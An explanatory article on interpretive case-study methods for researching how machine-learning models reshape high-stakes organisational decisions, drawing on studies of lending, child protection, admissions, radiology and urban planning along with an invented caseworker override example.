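# Interpretive case studies of how machine learning changes high-stakes decisions in organisations

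## What these studies investigate and where they came from

Interpretive case studies of machine learning are a branch of organisational research that examines what happens to a decision about a person, such as a diagnosis, a loan or a child-protection referral, once a computer model is used to help make it. A machine-learning model is a program that derives its rule for turning inputs into an output from past examples, instead of following a rule that a programmer wrote. The output may be a score, label, flag, recommendation or passage of text. Researchers in this field concentrate on high-stakes decisions, in which a mistake can harm the health, finances, liberty or livelihood of the decision subject (the patient, borrower or job applicant whom the decision is about). They interview the people around the model, watch them work, read the records and build an explanation from what they find.

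A loan officer might type an applicant's age, income and address into a form and get back a risk score. The bank can test the model that produces the score by running it on old loans and comparing its output with the record of who repaid. That record is the ground truth, the labels that the testers treat as correct. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen borrower who repaid as safer than a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted. The test doesn't show whether the officer sees the score before or after meeting the applicant, or whether the officer treats a middling score as a warning or ignores it. It also doesn't show who is responsible for a refusal or a bad loan, or what work the form has added or removed for the officer.

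*Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare* (Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka, 2026) describes eleven kinds of problem that arise when organisations put a working model into practice. In one of the studies reviewed, clinicians rarely received the medical histories that a tool produced, because overworked nurses had no time to print and deliver them. A more accurate tool would not have solved this problem. Child-welfare caseworkers worried about immediate danger, while their tool predicted a family's long-term risk of another referral. Care workers elsewhere had to gather and enter large amounts of data for a model. The list draws on 22 earlier studies, workshops with 15 practitioners, and more than 100 hours of observation and 53 interviews at an English social welfare organisation that was introducing a fall-prevention tool. It is good evidence that these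 problems occur, but it does not show how common they are.

### Models that advise and models that decide

A first question about any such setting is whether staff can depart from the model's output. Strich, Mayer and Fiedler (2021), in *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?*, describe both arrangements at one large banking group, which they call Main Finance. At first, loan consultants could change or ignore the lending software's recommendations. The version the bank launched in 2017 approves or refuses private loans of up to $100,000 and sets their terms, and consultants cannot alter the result. They still enter the customer's data and have to tell the customer the outcome.

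When a model is advisory, researchers can learn much from overrides, which are final decisions that depart from the model's output. They can ask who makes them, in which cases, and with what consequences for themselves. At Main Finance after 2017 there were no overrides to ask about, so Strich and colleagues studied how the change affected the consultants' sense of their profession. They interviewed 53 of the bank's employees and managers and 11 people at the software's supplier. The supplier's former chief executive described the consultants' question as "What is actually the sense of my being here?" Because this is a vendor's account of how consultants felt, a careful reader would want to hear from consultants too. Mayer, who co-wrote the study, reports in LMU's *How AI is changing occupational roles, skills, and career paths* that in radiology, loan consulting and recruiting the technology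 mostly does not replace people. This was true of the consultants at Main Finance, who kept working with the system after it had taken over their central task.

The same bank illustrates opacity, which means that users cannot see why a model gave a particular output. The bank's users lacked this explanation because the supplier did not share the lending rules with anyone at the bank. People often attribute opacity to mathematics too complex to follow, but European law required these rules to be comprehensible, and a few people at the supplier knew them. Researchers could not have discovered the supplier's role by examining the software alone.

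It is also hard to predict how professionals will use a formal right to override an algorithm. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reviews several field studies in which professionals made the final decision, and the results conflict. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners used their own judgement alongside a family-risk score. This narrowed the gap between the rates at which they sent Black and white children's cases for investigation to 9 per cent, from the 20 per cent that the algorithm alone would have produced. After a bail reform in Kentucky, judges overrode the recommended default towards harsher terms more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. To explain why discretion reduced a disparity in one place and widened it in another, a researcher has to find out how people in each place understood the score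 and their own job.

### What makes a study an interpretive case study

A case study is an in-depth study of one or a few settings that uses several kinds of evidence, typically interviews, observation and documents. *Interpretive case studies in IS research* (Walsham, 1995), an early guide for information systems (IS) researchers, describes frequent visits to a site over an extended period. Interpretivism is the view that explaining social action requires understanding what it means to the people involved. Suppose a bank's log shows that an officer approved a loan despite the model's low score. The officer may have known something about the applicant that the model lacked, may have distrusted the model, or may have misread the scale. The log entry would be the same in all three cases, so it can't show why the officer approved the loan. Interpretive researchers therefore treat people's understandings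 as part of what they have to explain.

Interpretive studies can use quantitative data. A decade later, Walsham stressed that "interpretive does not equal qualitative" and counted surveys among the legitimate sources of data. The studies examine the understandings of stakeholders, meaning every person or group that affects the decision system or is affected by it. At Main Finance, these include the supplier's engineers, the managers who bought the software, the consultants and the borrowers.

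In most of these studies, the researcher builds theory inductively, developing concepts and explanations from the collected material instead of testing a hypothesis fixed in advance. The reasons are practical as much as philosophical. Strich and colleagues chose a case study because few organisations had yet handed a whole decision to a model, and nobody knew which reactions to look for. Researchers need to know that before they can write a questionnaire.

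### Surveys, experiments and audits

Surveys are better than case studies at establishing how widespread something is. Industry surveys cited by Lee and colleagues found that roughly half of higher-education admissions offices were using AI tools by 2023, which a study of one office could not have shown. Surveys are weaker where the researcher does not know what to ask. In Walsham's example of a telephone-linked healthcare system, a survey found broadly favourable responses, but interviews revealed that some individuals had come to read "personal relationships" into their dealings with the technology.

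A model audit examines the model itself, including its data, its errors and how its output varies between groups or versions. Lee and colleagues began by comparing two versions of a model, trained on slightly different years of a selective American university's admissions records. The two performed almost equally well on held-out applications from one admissions round, with AUROC figures of 86.9 and 87.8 per cent. But when they scored 19,545 new applicants from 1 to 10, they gave different scores to 73.2 per cent of them. An auditor could stop there and warn that an applicant's chances depended on an arbitrary choice of training data.

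Lee and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether the choice of model affected admissions officers' decisions. For each application, they randomly chose which of two models' scores the officers saw. Among applicants on whom the models disagreed, random assignment made those shown with the higher score comparable to those shown with the lower one, so the difference between the two groups' admission rates estimates the average effect of showing the higher score. The difference was 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

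Admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score, but a simple correlation would have been misleading because strong applications presumably earned both high scores and places. The null result does not rule out an effect of about one percentage point, which would be sizeable given that officers admitted only about 4 per cent of the applicants in question. Every application also carried a score, so the experiment cannot show what officers would have done without one. Lee and colleagues plausibly suggest that officers treated the score as one input among many, but the experiment did not test how officers reasoned.

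*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) compared decisions made with and without a model. In an American child-protection agency, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For a random set of families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely a child was to be removed to foster care within two years. Access to the score cut children's later hospital admissions for injury by 21 per cent. The overall rate of investigation stayed the same, and workers did not investigate more of the children with high scores. A case study of the agency could hardly have established the fall in admissions, because it would have had no comparable group of families without the tool.

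The reason for the improvement is less certain. Grimon and Mills analysed the notes that teams typed during their discussions. These suggest that workers with the score no longer had to search through family history and focused instead on what had recently changed. But the notes contain only what a team member chose to write down. An observer in the room could have seen who opened the tool and when, whose interpretation of the score prevailed, and what went unrecorded.

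Laboratory experiments allow tighter control than either of these trials. Researchers can invent cases and deliberately include wrong scores, which would be indefensible with a real child or applicant. But participants decide outside their usual team and aren't accountable for the result. Grimon and Mills also doubt that findings from online experiments carry over to complex social policy settings.

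Case studies are most useful for questions that begin with "how" or "why". Walsham noted in 1995 that interpretive and positivist researchers agreed on this point. Yin, a leading writer on case studies, recommended them for the same questions and took a positivist approach, holding that research should test general claims about a reality independent of the researcher.

### Barley's two hospitals

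Many of these studies follow a design that predates machine learning in the workplace. Barley (1986), in *Technology as an Occasion for Structuring*, studied the radiology departments of two Massachusetts hospitals as they began using computed tomography (CT) scanners, which build cross-sectional images of the body from X-rays. Black, Carlile and Repenning (2004) recount in *A Dynamic Theory of Expertise and Occupational Boundaries in New Technology Implementation* that organisational researchers at the time leaned towards one of two positions. Some used a technology's physical properties to explain its effects on behaviour, and had to add more and more qualifications as findings conflicted. Others looked at how people used and modified a technology from day to day, and expected no regular effects.

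Barley shadowed radiologists and technologists (the staff who run the machines) before the scanners arrived and for nearly nine months afterwards. He recorded who gave directions, who asked questions and who corrected whom, and sorted these exchanges into recurring patterns, which he called scripts.

At the hospital he called Suburban, an experienced radiologist and two experienced technologists started the unit with two newcomers, and by the end of the third week they were beginning to solve problems together. Then five radiologists who did not know CT began rotating through the unit. The technologists discreetly taught their superiors and even interpreted scans for them. The radiologists, anxious and embarrassed, became hostile and withdrew to their office, and the technologists took over the routine decisions.

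Urban, the second hospital, paired two knowledgeable radiologists with eight technologists from other kinds of imaging. The radiologists gave orders without reasons, contradicted themselves and took over the controls. The technologists saw no method in the orders and kept asking for more, which convinced the radiologists that the technologists were not trying to learn. Inexperienced radiologists eventually rotated through this unit too, but unlike those at the first hospital, they asked the technologists for help and stayed in the room. Doctors at Urban kept more of their authority throughout than those at the first hospital. Barley also measured the share of operational decisions that doctors made over time, and concluded that identical scanners had led to "divergent forms of organization".

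The two units began with different mixes of experience, so the comparison is not controlled. Black and colleagues made that difference central to their explanation. In their simulation of the two departments, a new machine brings benefits soonest when expertise is balanced between the occupations.

Hunter (2010), in *Same technology, different outcome?*, re-analysed Barley's data using a transformation suited to proportions, a curve instead of a straight line, and fewer variables to mark the phases. On those assumptions, the two departments did not differ in how fast they shifted decisions away from doctors or in how many phases the shift took. This is a serious objection to the claim that the departments' structures diverged measurably. It does not affect Barley's observations of the exchanges around the scanner, which rest on his field notes rather than the regression.

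The study became a template because its design let readers see a technology's effects taking shape. Both places had the same machine, so the machine alone could not explain any difference between them. Observations from before it arrived provided a baseline, and the scripts connected small exchanges in the scanner room to who held authority in the department. Johnson, Langley and colleagues, who reprinted Barley's article in a 2007 book on strategy research, called it "extremely well designed". Barley explained his procedure in *Images of Imaging* (1990), where he argued that participant observation and quantitative analysis can work together.

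Researchers have since applied the approach to machine learning, in radiology and other fields. In *Knowing Enough to Be Dangerous*, Leonardi and Leavell (2026) compared two urban planning organisations. The two used the same AI simulation tool very differently, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* (2026). Barley came to think that workplace studies were too narrow for the newer tools. In *Beyond design and use*, Bailey and Barley (2020) urged researchers to connect differences in how a technology is used with the power and ideology of those who promote it, and with the institutional changes that follow.

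### The order of the work

A researcher starting such a study first settles on a stance, then chooses a setting, negotiates entry and decides whose accounts to collect. The researcher then conducts interviews, observes, and searches the records to learn how the model was built and what it did in particular cases. Analysis starts during the fieldwork because the researcher can often use an early explanation to decide whom to interview next. Finally, the researcher tests that explanation against the evidence that fits it worst.

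## Choosing a stance on people, meaning and technology

Before collecting data, a researcher has to decide what will count as a fact about a decision. When a bank refuses a loan, the log entry and the loan officer's explanation are both candidates, but they may conflict. The researcher also has to decide whether a technology has effects apart from the way people use it. A researcher who thinks it does can look for the effects of a risk score across many agencies, while one who thinks it doesn't will expect what the score is and does to depend on how each office uses it.

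Orlikowski and Baroudi (1990), in *Studying Information Technology in Organizations*, sorted the assumptions behind this kind of research into three sets. The first concerns reality, for example whether an organisation's structure exists apart from what its members do. The second concerns knowledge, namely what evidence can support a claim and which methods produce it. The third concerns the purpose of research and the researcher's part in it. Orlikowski and Baroudi doubted that information systems researchers could be neutral observers, because people in organisations take up the findings and act on them. For example, caseworkers who learn from a study that managers count overriding the model as a mistake might record fewer overrides.

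Few researchers seem to have made these choices deliberately. Orlikowski and Baroudi classified 155 empirical articles from four mainstream American outlets between 1983 and 1988. They counted five (3.2 per cent) as interpretive and the other 150 as positivist. Interpretive work has since become more common. Doolin, in *Alternative Views of Case Research in Information Systems*, counted 39 positivist and 11 interpretive studies among 50 case studies from 1989 to 1993. *Towards Mindful Case Study Research in IS*, a review of 327 case studies from 2001 to 2010, found the two approaches about equally strong. The reviews covered different journals, so they give only a rough idea of how fast the change came.

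### One override

An invented example makes the differences between stances easier to see. A teacher reports that a seven-year-old has come to school hungry several times. The child-protection agency's model gives the family a risk score of 18 out of 20, and agency rules recommend an investigation at 16 or above. The caseworker rings the school, reads the file and closes the referral without investigating. She picks "historical information" from a drop-down list of reasons. Her supervisor countersigns, as the rules require whenever someone overrides a high score.

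The caseworker later tells a researcher that the score was high because the mother had been in care as a child. The caseworker's team calls such scores "history scores". The agency is short of investigators that week.

### Interpretivism: what the override meant

Walsham takes from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz the idea that a researcher's data are "our own constructions of other people's constructions". When a caseworker tells a researcher why she closed a referral, she is putting together an explanation after the event, for a stranger, and it does not exactly reproduce her reasons at the time. The researcher then chooses which parts to write down and how to word them. The explanation is still evidence, but the researcher has to keep track of who constructed what.

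John Van Maanen, who studied organisations ethnographically, called participants' own constructions first-order data and the researcher's constructions second-order concepts. The team's phrase "history score" is first-order. The researcher might propose "inherited risk" as a second-order concept for the danger that a family appears to carry because of its parents' records, even if no caseworker has ever used those words. Van Maanen warned that a long stay in the field is not enough to produce such concepts, which also require good theory and insightful analysis.

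Interpretive researchers also aim for what Geertz called thick description, an account of an action that includes what it meant to the people involved. In his example, set in Morocco in 1912, a man he calls Cohen took sheep from a group of Berbers, and the French imprisoned him. Cohen had taken the sheep as compensation, after members of the same group had robbed and nearly killed him. It would be true to record only that a man took some sheep, but that would leave out what the act meant to him.

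The word "override" in the agency's log could be misleading in the same way. The caseworker may think she screened the referral as she would have before the model arrived, without overruling anything, and that the software labelled the result. An interpretive researcher would therefore ask the caseworker, the supervisor and, if possible, the mother what the score and the closure meant to them. The researcher would record their words and disagreements, and might conclude that the team treats a high score as a description of the past and sees correcting for it as an ordinary part of doing the job competently.

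Interpretivists treat such meanings as part of the action itself. Orlikowski and Baroudi cite the philosopher Brian Fay's example that people can trade in a market only because they share some idea of private property and exchange. Likewise, nobody can override a score unless the agency's staff understand it as a recommendation.

Interpretivists disagree about how far this goes. In what Orlikowski and Baroudi call the weak constructionist view, the researcher tries to understand meanings that people already share, and the results can complement a survey or an experiment. In the strong view, the researcher's own concepts partly create the thing under study, so interpretive work should replace positivist work. Orlikowski and Baroudi illustrate the strong view with a baseball umpire who says of balls and strikes, "They ain't nothin' till I calls them." A researcher who hopes to check interviews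 against model logs or children's later injuries needs to take the weak view.

### Yin and Eisenhardt: when overrides happen

Positivist case researchers assume that there is a reason the referral closed, whether or not anyone describes it correctly. They want an explanation that could hold in other agencies and that other researchers could test. Yin therefore asks for a design before fieldwork starts. The design sets out the research question, any propositions, the unit of analysis (such as a single decision or a whole office), the logic that connects the data to the propositions, and the criteria for interpreting the findings. On this strict view, a researcher who has to make a major change should revise the design and start again.

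The management scholar Kathleen Eisenhardt (1989) is more flexible. She treats early questions and propositions as tentative and allows "controlled opportunism" during fieldwork, but she still looks for sharply defined, measurable constructs.

Eisenhardt and Yin both reason from case to case as an experimenter reasons from one experiment to the next, rather than treating a case as a sample of one. The researcher picks another case where the theory predicts either the same result (literal replication) or a different result for a stated reason (theoretical replication). Eisenhardt suggests four to ten cases, while Yin accepts a single case in some circumstances, such as when it could disconfirm an existing theory.

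In the invented agency, a positivist might first propose that caseworkers override high scores when they have relevant information that the model lacks. A rival proposition is that they override them when investigators are scarce. For each high-scoring referral, the researcher would record the score, the outcome, the number of investigators available and whether the caseworker had information the model lacked. A second researcher should be able to apply the same definitions and get the same entries. Studying another office with similar telephone access to schools would be a literal replication. Studying an office where staff see only the score and a short summary would be a theoretical replication, because the researcher would expect fewer overrides there if the first proposition is right.

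The single override fits both propositions, because the caseworker had spoken to the school and the agency was short of staff. A positivist would draw no conclusion from it alone. If the supervisor attributed the override to the shortage and the caseworker attributed it to the mother's history, the positivist would look for further evidence to decide who was right. An interpretive researcher would also want to know why their explanations differed.

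Orlikowski and Baroudi credit positivist research with high standards of rigour and replicability, but they object that people in such studies often have to answer in the researcher's categories. If the recording form had no place for "history scores", the researcher could count every override correctly and never learn why the team considered some high scores ordinary.

### Critical realism: what had to be in place

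Critical realists accept that reality exists independently of anyone's knowledge of it, and that knowledge is a social product and may be wrong. The philosopher Roy Bhaskar developed the position in the 1970s. Its central idea is the mechanism, a causal power that may be at work even when another mechanism counteracts it and nobody can see its effect. Researchers therefore cannot rely on regular patterns alone. They reason backwards from an event to what must have been in place for it to happen.

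Critical realism and interpretivism are compatible. In 2006 Walsham still held that knowledge of human action is socially constructed, but he accepted as plausible the critical realist's claim that an objective reality exists. He counted critical realism as one possible philosophical basis for interpretive research.

A critical realist would ask what allowed a score of 18 to end in a closed referral. The caseworker's reasoning is one cause. But if the developers trained the model on decades of public records, families with long records may score higher whatever their present circumstances. The shortage of investigators also encourages the team to close referrals, although the need for a countersignature discourages it. The researcher would conduct interviews and collect staffing records, agency rules and documents about the training data. The researcher would also look for weeks in which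 investigators had time to spare. If the team still closed "history score" referrals in those weeks, the shortage would be a weaker explanation.

The researcher might conclude that old records raise some scores and that caseworkers resist those scores. The agency's statistics could then show no link between a mother's time in care and an investigation, even though both mechanisms were operating. A null result therefore doesn't prove that a model has no effect. But a researcher could misuse this reasoning to explain away almost any finding by proposing another hidden mechanism. The best protection against this is to study cases where one of the mechanisms is absent.

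### Practice-based views: what the score becomes in use

Orlikowski (2000), in *Using Technology and Constituting Structures*, distinguishes a technological artefact from a technology-in-practice. The artefact is the bundle of material and symbolic properties that someone can install. The technology-in-practice is the structure that people produce by repeatedly using those properties. Orlikowski uses "structure" to mean rules and resources that shape what people do. The idea comes from the sociologist Anthony Giddens, who argued that structures exist only in people's activity.

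This view was a change for Orlikowski, who, like other earlier researchers, had written as if designers built structures into a technology and users then took them up. Software does not structure anyone's work if nobody uses it. Her example is tax software, which most people ignore until the filing deadline approaches. Some then use it to prepare a return, and others could just print blank forms and fill them in by hand.

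Orlikowski also says that use is "not infinitely malleable", because a technology's physical properties limit it and people have fewer ways to use a technology that belongs to a larger system. For example, an air traffic controller's workstation allows less variation in use than a home computer. The loan consultants at Main Finance could not alter the software's result, so they had much less choice in how they used it than the invented caseworker.

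Two of Orlikowski's studies followed the same office software, Lotus Notes. *An Interview with Wanda Orlikowski* (Shove, Baeriswyl and Orlikowski, 2025) recounts that one large consulting firm distributed thousands of copies, but little changed. At a company called Zeta, customer support staff gradually reworked their jobs around the software over two years. As with Barley's two hospitals, the contrast shows that the software alone did not determine the result. It cannot show which difference between the workplaces was responsible, because consultants and support staff had different jobs to begin with.

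To understand the override, a practice researcher would watch the team handle many referrals. The researcher might find that caseworkers open the score only after making up their minds, to see whether they will need a countersignature. They would then care a great deal whether a score was 15 or 16, but hardly at all whether it was 17 or 20. The designers may have intended the score as a prediction, but the team would be making it a paperwork threshold each time it screened a referral.

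This approach also draws on the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who argued in 1987 that people use plans as a resource in responding to their circumstances, and that plans do not determine what they do. An agency's official flowchart for screening referrals is therefore poor evidence of what staff do, though it is good evidence of what they can appeal to when questioned. Suchman's later work helped Orlikowski develop her position further. Orlikowski (2007), in *Sociomaterial Practices*, writes of the "constitutive entanglement" of the social and the material, meaning that each helps make the other what it is. Orlikowski and Scott (2008), in *The entanglement of technology and work in organizations*, question whether researchers should treat technology, work and organisations as separate things.

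To a sociomaterial researcher, the "high-risk family" came about through the care records, the 20-point scale, the cut-off and the caseworker's reading of them together. The researcher would not ask how the score influenced the caseworker, because asking that would treat the two as already complete before they met. This view helps researchers notice that the category is not simply a fact about the family. It is less helpful to a director who wants to know what would happen if the agency switched the model off, because answering that requires separating the model from everything else.

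Researchers can study practices by observing everyday work without accepting the sociomaterial position that people and technology are inseparable. This follows from the distinction in *Theorizing Practice and Practicing Theory* (Feldman and Orlikowski, 2011) between empirical, theoretical and philosophical approaches to practice.

Leonardi and Barley (2010) identify a different weakness in much of the research on how people construct technology. Researchers were so eager to show that technology does not determine behaviour that they paid too little attention to its material properties and to power. In the invented agency, somebody set the cut-off at 16 and somebody decided to require a second signature only for overrides of high scores. A researcher who watched only the caseworkers might never meet those people.

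Machine learning adds a further difficulty because a risk score is a claim about what is likely to happen, whereas a scanner produces images and Lotus Notes stores documents. The editorial *Beyond the tool view of AI* (2026) stresses that such claims are based on patterns in data, while professional expertise has historically had other foundations. The caseworker's override therefore involves two ways of knowing about a family as well as two conclusions about it. Researchers in the office also can't see part of what the model does. Orlikowski says that practice researchers still find it challenging to study digital systems that are distributed and hard to observe, including machine learning and large language models.

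### What theory is for

Researchers also have to decide when to use theory. Walsham says it can guide design and data collection from the start, be part of the repeated cycle of collecting and analysing data, or be the final product of the study.

Orlikowski's eight-month study of a software consulting firm is an example of the first. The firm had introduced tools that automated parts of programming. Orlikowski and Baroudi write that she arrived with a theoretical framework that focused her questions and observations, but used no fixed questionnaire. She found that the tools reinforced an existing division between technical and functional staff and caused conflict in project teams.

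Walsham and Sundeep Sahay used theory in the second way. During a three-year study of mapping software in Indian district administration, they revised their theory as they collected data and read more. They settled late on actor-network theory, which follows how people and objects become linked into networks. Walsham's example of the third way is a later study in which Orlikowski built concepts from fieldwork on programming tools at two organisations, then connected them to an existing distinction between incremental and radical change.

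A theory that guides the fieldwork can also narrow it. The organisational theorist Karl Weick wrote that information systems researchers "usually expect to see rational systems, and they usually find them". A researcher who comes to the agency with a theory of trust will probably ask caseworkers how far they trust the score, treat each override as a sign of distrust, and regard the countersignature and the shortage of investigators as background. The interviews may even seem to confirm the theory, because the questions lead caseworkers to talk about trust.

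A researcher who starts without a theory still has expectations and will just be less aware of them. Walsham admits that the choice of theory is subjective and comes from the researcher's experience, background and interests. He advises reading widely, not settling on one theory too early, and showing colleagues how the data and theory connect while there is still time to change course. He saw one doctoral student get "locked in" to a set of themes after putting great effort into tagging passages with them in software. A simple safeguard is to keep a running list of observations that the chosen theory does not explain and take it into the next round of interviews.

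### Did the decisions get better?

The main objection to interpretivism is that it cannot establish whether a decision got better or worse. Suppose a month after the caseworker closed the referral, a hospital treated the child for an injury. An interpretive study can explain why closing it made sense to her, but not whether discounting "history scores" leaves more children in danger, which is what the agency's director wants to know. Some critics add that if every account is a construction, the researcher has no reason to prefer one to another.

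The critics' additional point is easier to answer. Interpretive researchers can reject an account that ignores the supervisor's evidence or relies on a misreading of the screen, and Klein and Myers (1999) proposed principles for judging interpretive field studies. Readers can use such standards to judge whether the researcher has understood the caseworker, but not whether the caseworker was right about the child.

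A stronger reply to the main objection is that someone has to decide what "better" means before measuring it. The score in Grimon and Mills's trial predicted removal to foster care. Removal is an official decision, so a model could predict it well partly by reproducing an agency's habits. An interpretive study can uncover those habits. Grimon and Mills judged the tool's effect by hospital admissions for injury, which depend less on the agency's own choices. That measure still misses the distress of a needless investigation and neglect that never leads to a hospital visit. Interviews with families and caseworkers can reveal such omissions.

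This reply is only partial, because discovering that a measure is incomplete does not show whether injuries rose or fell. To find that out, researchers need a comparison such as Grimon and Mills's randomised trial. Caseworkers would be unlikely to notice a change in injury rates from their own cases, and they could sincerely believe in a tool that was doing harm. Weak constructionists and critical realists can use a trial's results alongside their interviews, but strong constructionists cannot treat those results as an independent check, so the objection is much stronger against them.

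Another response is to judge the arrangements openly. Critical research, as Orlikowski and Baroudi describe it, aims to expose domination and help end it. It is a separate tradition from critical realism. Its supporters argue that interviews are not enough, because people often cannot see the conditions that constrain them. Orlikowski and Baroudi's example is Smith's study of electronic checkout systems in 16 retail firms. In eight firms with a history of tight managerial control, managers used the systems to make workers' jobs less skilled and to centralise decisions. In the other eight, where work had been more skilled, the systems gave local managers information and more autonomy.

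Smith's comparison supports the conclusion that workers in the first group lost out, if the reader accepts control over one's work as a proper standard. It does not establish whether the shops served customers better. Similarly, a critical study of the child-protection agency could show that the countersignature rule discourages caseworkers from using their judgement, without showing whether children are safer when caseworkers use it.

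A researcher who wants to make claims about children's safety therefore has to ask the agency, before fieldwork begins, for outcome records and for data from before it began using the model. The agency may have discarded this data or may refuse to share it.

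## Selecting cases and securing access

The access a researcher needs depends on what the case is. In the invented child-protection agency, a researcher who wants to know why one referral was closed needs the family's file and an hour with the caseworker. Learning how the team treats high scores takes weeks in its office. To find out why the cut-off is 16, the researcher has to talk to managers, and perhaps to the company that built the model. To explain why caseworkers override the same model often in one county and seldom in the next, the researcher needs access to both agencies.

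Darke, Shanks and Broadbent (1998), in *Successfully completing case study research*, advise researchers to derive the unit of analysis, which is what they choose to study, from the main research question. The unit can be a person, a group, an organisation or an event, and a complete set of data about one unit makes one case. Shanks, for example, asked why organisations find it hard to plan their data strategically. He studied one organisation's data administration group and that group's dealings with project teams.

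A model is an awkward unit of analysis because it may change. A supplier can retrain it, and an agency can move the cut-off. Lee and colleagues compared two admissions models that were about equally accurate but gave most applicants different scores. The case description should therefore record which version staff used and when.

The case can also be wider than any organisation. In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) studied the whole field of AI systems meant to combat human trafficking. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they interviewed 14 people from law enforcement, companies, research and survivor support. The interviewees shared a broad aim but worked under different institutions, which shaped what they recognised as an ethical problem. Some features of escort advertisements that developers use as signs of trafficking also appear in advertisements for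 consensual sex work. A study of one police unit could easily have missed how differently other groups see these features. However, 14 interviews spread over a field are not enough to follow any single decision from start to finish.

### One site or several

Researchers in this field mostly choose cases for what they can learn from them, a method called purposive sampling. If they picked two or three agencies at random, they would probably miss the phenomenon they wanted to study.

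A typical case suits a researcher who wants to describe ordinary practice, but it is hard to know which cases are typical. An agency where caseworkers override one high score in eight is typical only if other agencies have similar rates, and the researcher can know that only if someone has measured them. An extreme case makes a process easier to see. Main Finance took away all of its consultants' discretion over private loans, so the effect on their sense of their profession was hard to miss. But because they lost all of it, the bank is weak evidence about consultants who keep some discretion.

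Darke and colleagues cite Yin for two more reasons to study a single case. A critical case meets all the conditions for testing a theory. For example, an agency that explains every score in full would be a critical case for the theory that caseworkers override scores because nobody explains them. Frequent overrides there would count against the theory. A revelatory case lets researchers study something they previously could not, such as the inside of a company that keeps its lending model secret.

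Units inside one organisation share an employer and usually a supplier, so neither can easily explain a difference between the units. The researcher also avoids negotiating access to a second organisation. Keutel and Mellis (2011), in *Interpretive Case Study Research*, needed only one software project for their study of a German insurance company, but began by observing two because they couldn't know beforehand which would produce more of the situations that interested them. They dropped the less useful one once they had seen how each developed. The weakness of comparing units in one organisation is that they aren't independent. If two child-protection teams share a manager who dislikes overrides, comparing them will not reveal the manager's influence.

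To see that influence, the researcher needs to study another organisation. There is no ideal number of cases, and each one takes time away from the others. Darke and colleagues describe one study that covered 26 organisations. Its researchers could look for a relationship between business strategy and computing infrastructure, but they could not spend months at each organisation.

Researchers do not have to choose all their cases at the start. In theoretical sampling, they choose the next case to develop or challenge an emerging explanation. Suppose that caseworkers in the first agency override high scores mainly after ringing a school. The researcher might next look for an agency whose staff have no time to ring anyone. If overrides are just as common there, the calls matter less than they seemed to. Do-Ngoc and Carmel instead decided in advance to look for organisations with different kinds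 of intervention and technology. Such variety helps researchers find the range of views in a field, but makes it hard to isolate the reason for a particular difference.

### When to arrive

Barley's observations from before the CT scanners arrived gave him a baseline, but such baselines are imperfect because organisations start changing while they wait for a new technology. Leavell (2022), in *The Future Isn't What It Used to Be*, followed two water agencies for three years before they were due to install automated digital meters. The meters involve no machine learning, but the same study design can be used for technologies that do. Leavell spent more than 830 hours observing, conducted over 90 interviews and collected some 13,000 pages of documents. People's predictions about the meters changed the agencies' formal structures before anyone had used one, and also affected which meters the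 agencies chose.

A researcher who reaches a hospital a month before its diagnostic model goes live may record a department that has already reorganised for it. Asking when staff first heard about the model and what has changed since gives a better idea of the baseline.

A researcher who arrives when a model is launched can see confusion and improvisation that people later forget, but may mistake temporary trouble for a permanent problem. Once routines have settled, the researcher can see how people use the model in ordinary work, but has to rely on memories and records to learn how that use developed. Darke and colleagues recount a study by Michael Myers of new information systems in three New Zealand organisations, where the success of a system was a matter of interpretation and the interpretations changed over time. A single visit would have recorded only the interpretations held at that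 point.

The research question can determine which cases are suitable. Keutel and Mellis wanted to study how analysts perceived risks when working out what a new system should do, so they accepted only projects that had not yet begun this work. They also wanted a project in Germany that would last between six and 18 months. Writing down such conditions before the search makes it harder to choose the most accessible site and justify the choice afterwards.

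### One simulation, two planning organisations

Leonardi and Leavell's comparison of two urban planning organisations shows both the value and the limits of a well-chosen contrast. The study is at the edge of this field because planning decisions affect a whole region and nobody gets an individual score. Since the 1960s, American law has required urban areas of more than 50,000 people to have an organisation for long-range planning. The researchers studied two of these organisations in the western United States, which they call Ocean and Mountain. Both adopted UrbanSim, simulation software that uses machine learning to predict the effects of policy 20 years ahead, down to single parcels of land.

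According to Cambridge Judge Business School, planners at Ocean presented these predictions as vividly as they could. They used 3D graphics, stressed how detailed the data was and how sophisticated the computing was, and spoke of what "will happen". Members of the public became emotionally immersed in the pictures and stopped separating them from the future itself. The planners were then marginalised, because people who thought they could already see the future had little need of someone to interpret it.

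Mountain's planners used ordinary charts and graphs, left out detail and combined UrbanSim with other exploratory tools. They kept discussions about what residents wanted separate from the modelling and limited lay people's part in it. Their audiences treated the outputs as more abstract, and the planners kept their position as the people who could turn general hopes into a plan. Leonardi and Leavell call Ocean's approach enhancement and Mountain's modulation. They use the term "artificial certainty" for the illusion that a complex and uncertain future is knowable.

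As with Barley's scanners, the shared technology cannot account for the difference. Several other things could, including the audience. A modeller at Mountain had learned from working directly with city and county commissioners that busy politicians throw detailed reports away, and said, "I give them what they want." On this account, Mountain's restraint came from knowing its readers, and preserving uncertainty was a by-product. Officials who deal with planners regularly may also defer to them more than the public does, regardless of the graphics.

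The planners' earlier standing is another possible explanation. Planners with little authority have more reason to impress people with technology, so weak authority could have been a cause of the vivid presentations as well as a result. Regional planning organisations also vary in size and activities, and most have few statutory powers, so a planner's influence probably depends heavily on local politics. Even the shared software needs checking because, although two hospitals can own identical scanners, two regions have to run a simulation on different local data.

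Mountain also differed from Ocean in the detail it showed, how it involved the public and what it told people the model was for. Two cases can't show which of these differences mattered most. A useful third case would be an organisation that shows the public spectacular 3D forecasts but doesn't involve them in the modelling. UrbanSim's *How Useful are Urban Models in 2022?* (2022) reports that fourteen American planning organisations like Mountain and Ocean were using the software in 2022, so such a case may exist, although the count is the vendor's own.

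The study draws on 110 interviews and more than 72 hours of observation. The observation amounts to about nine working days across both sites, far less than Leavell spent at the water agencies. The comparison therefore depends heavily on what people told the interviewers, including how audiences reacted.

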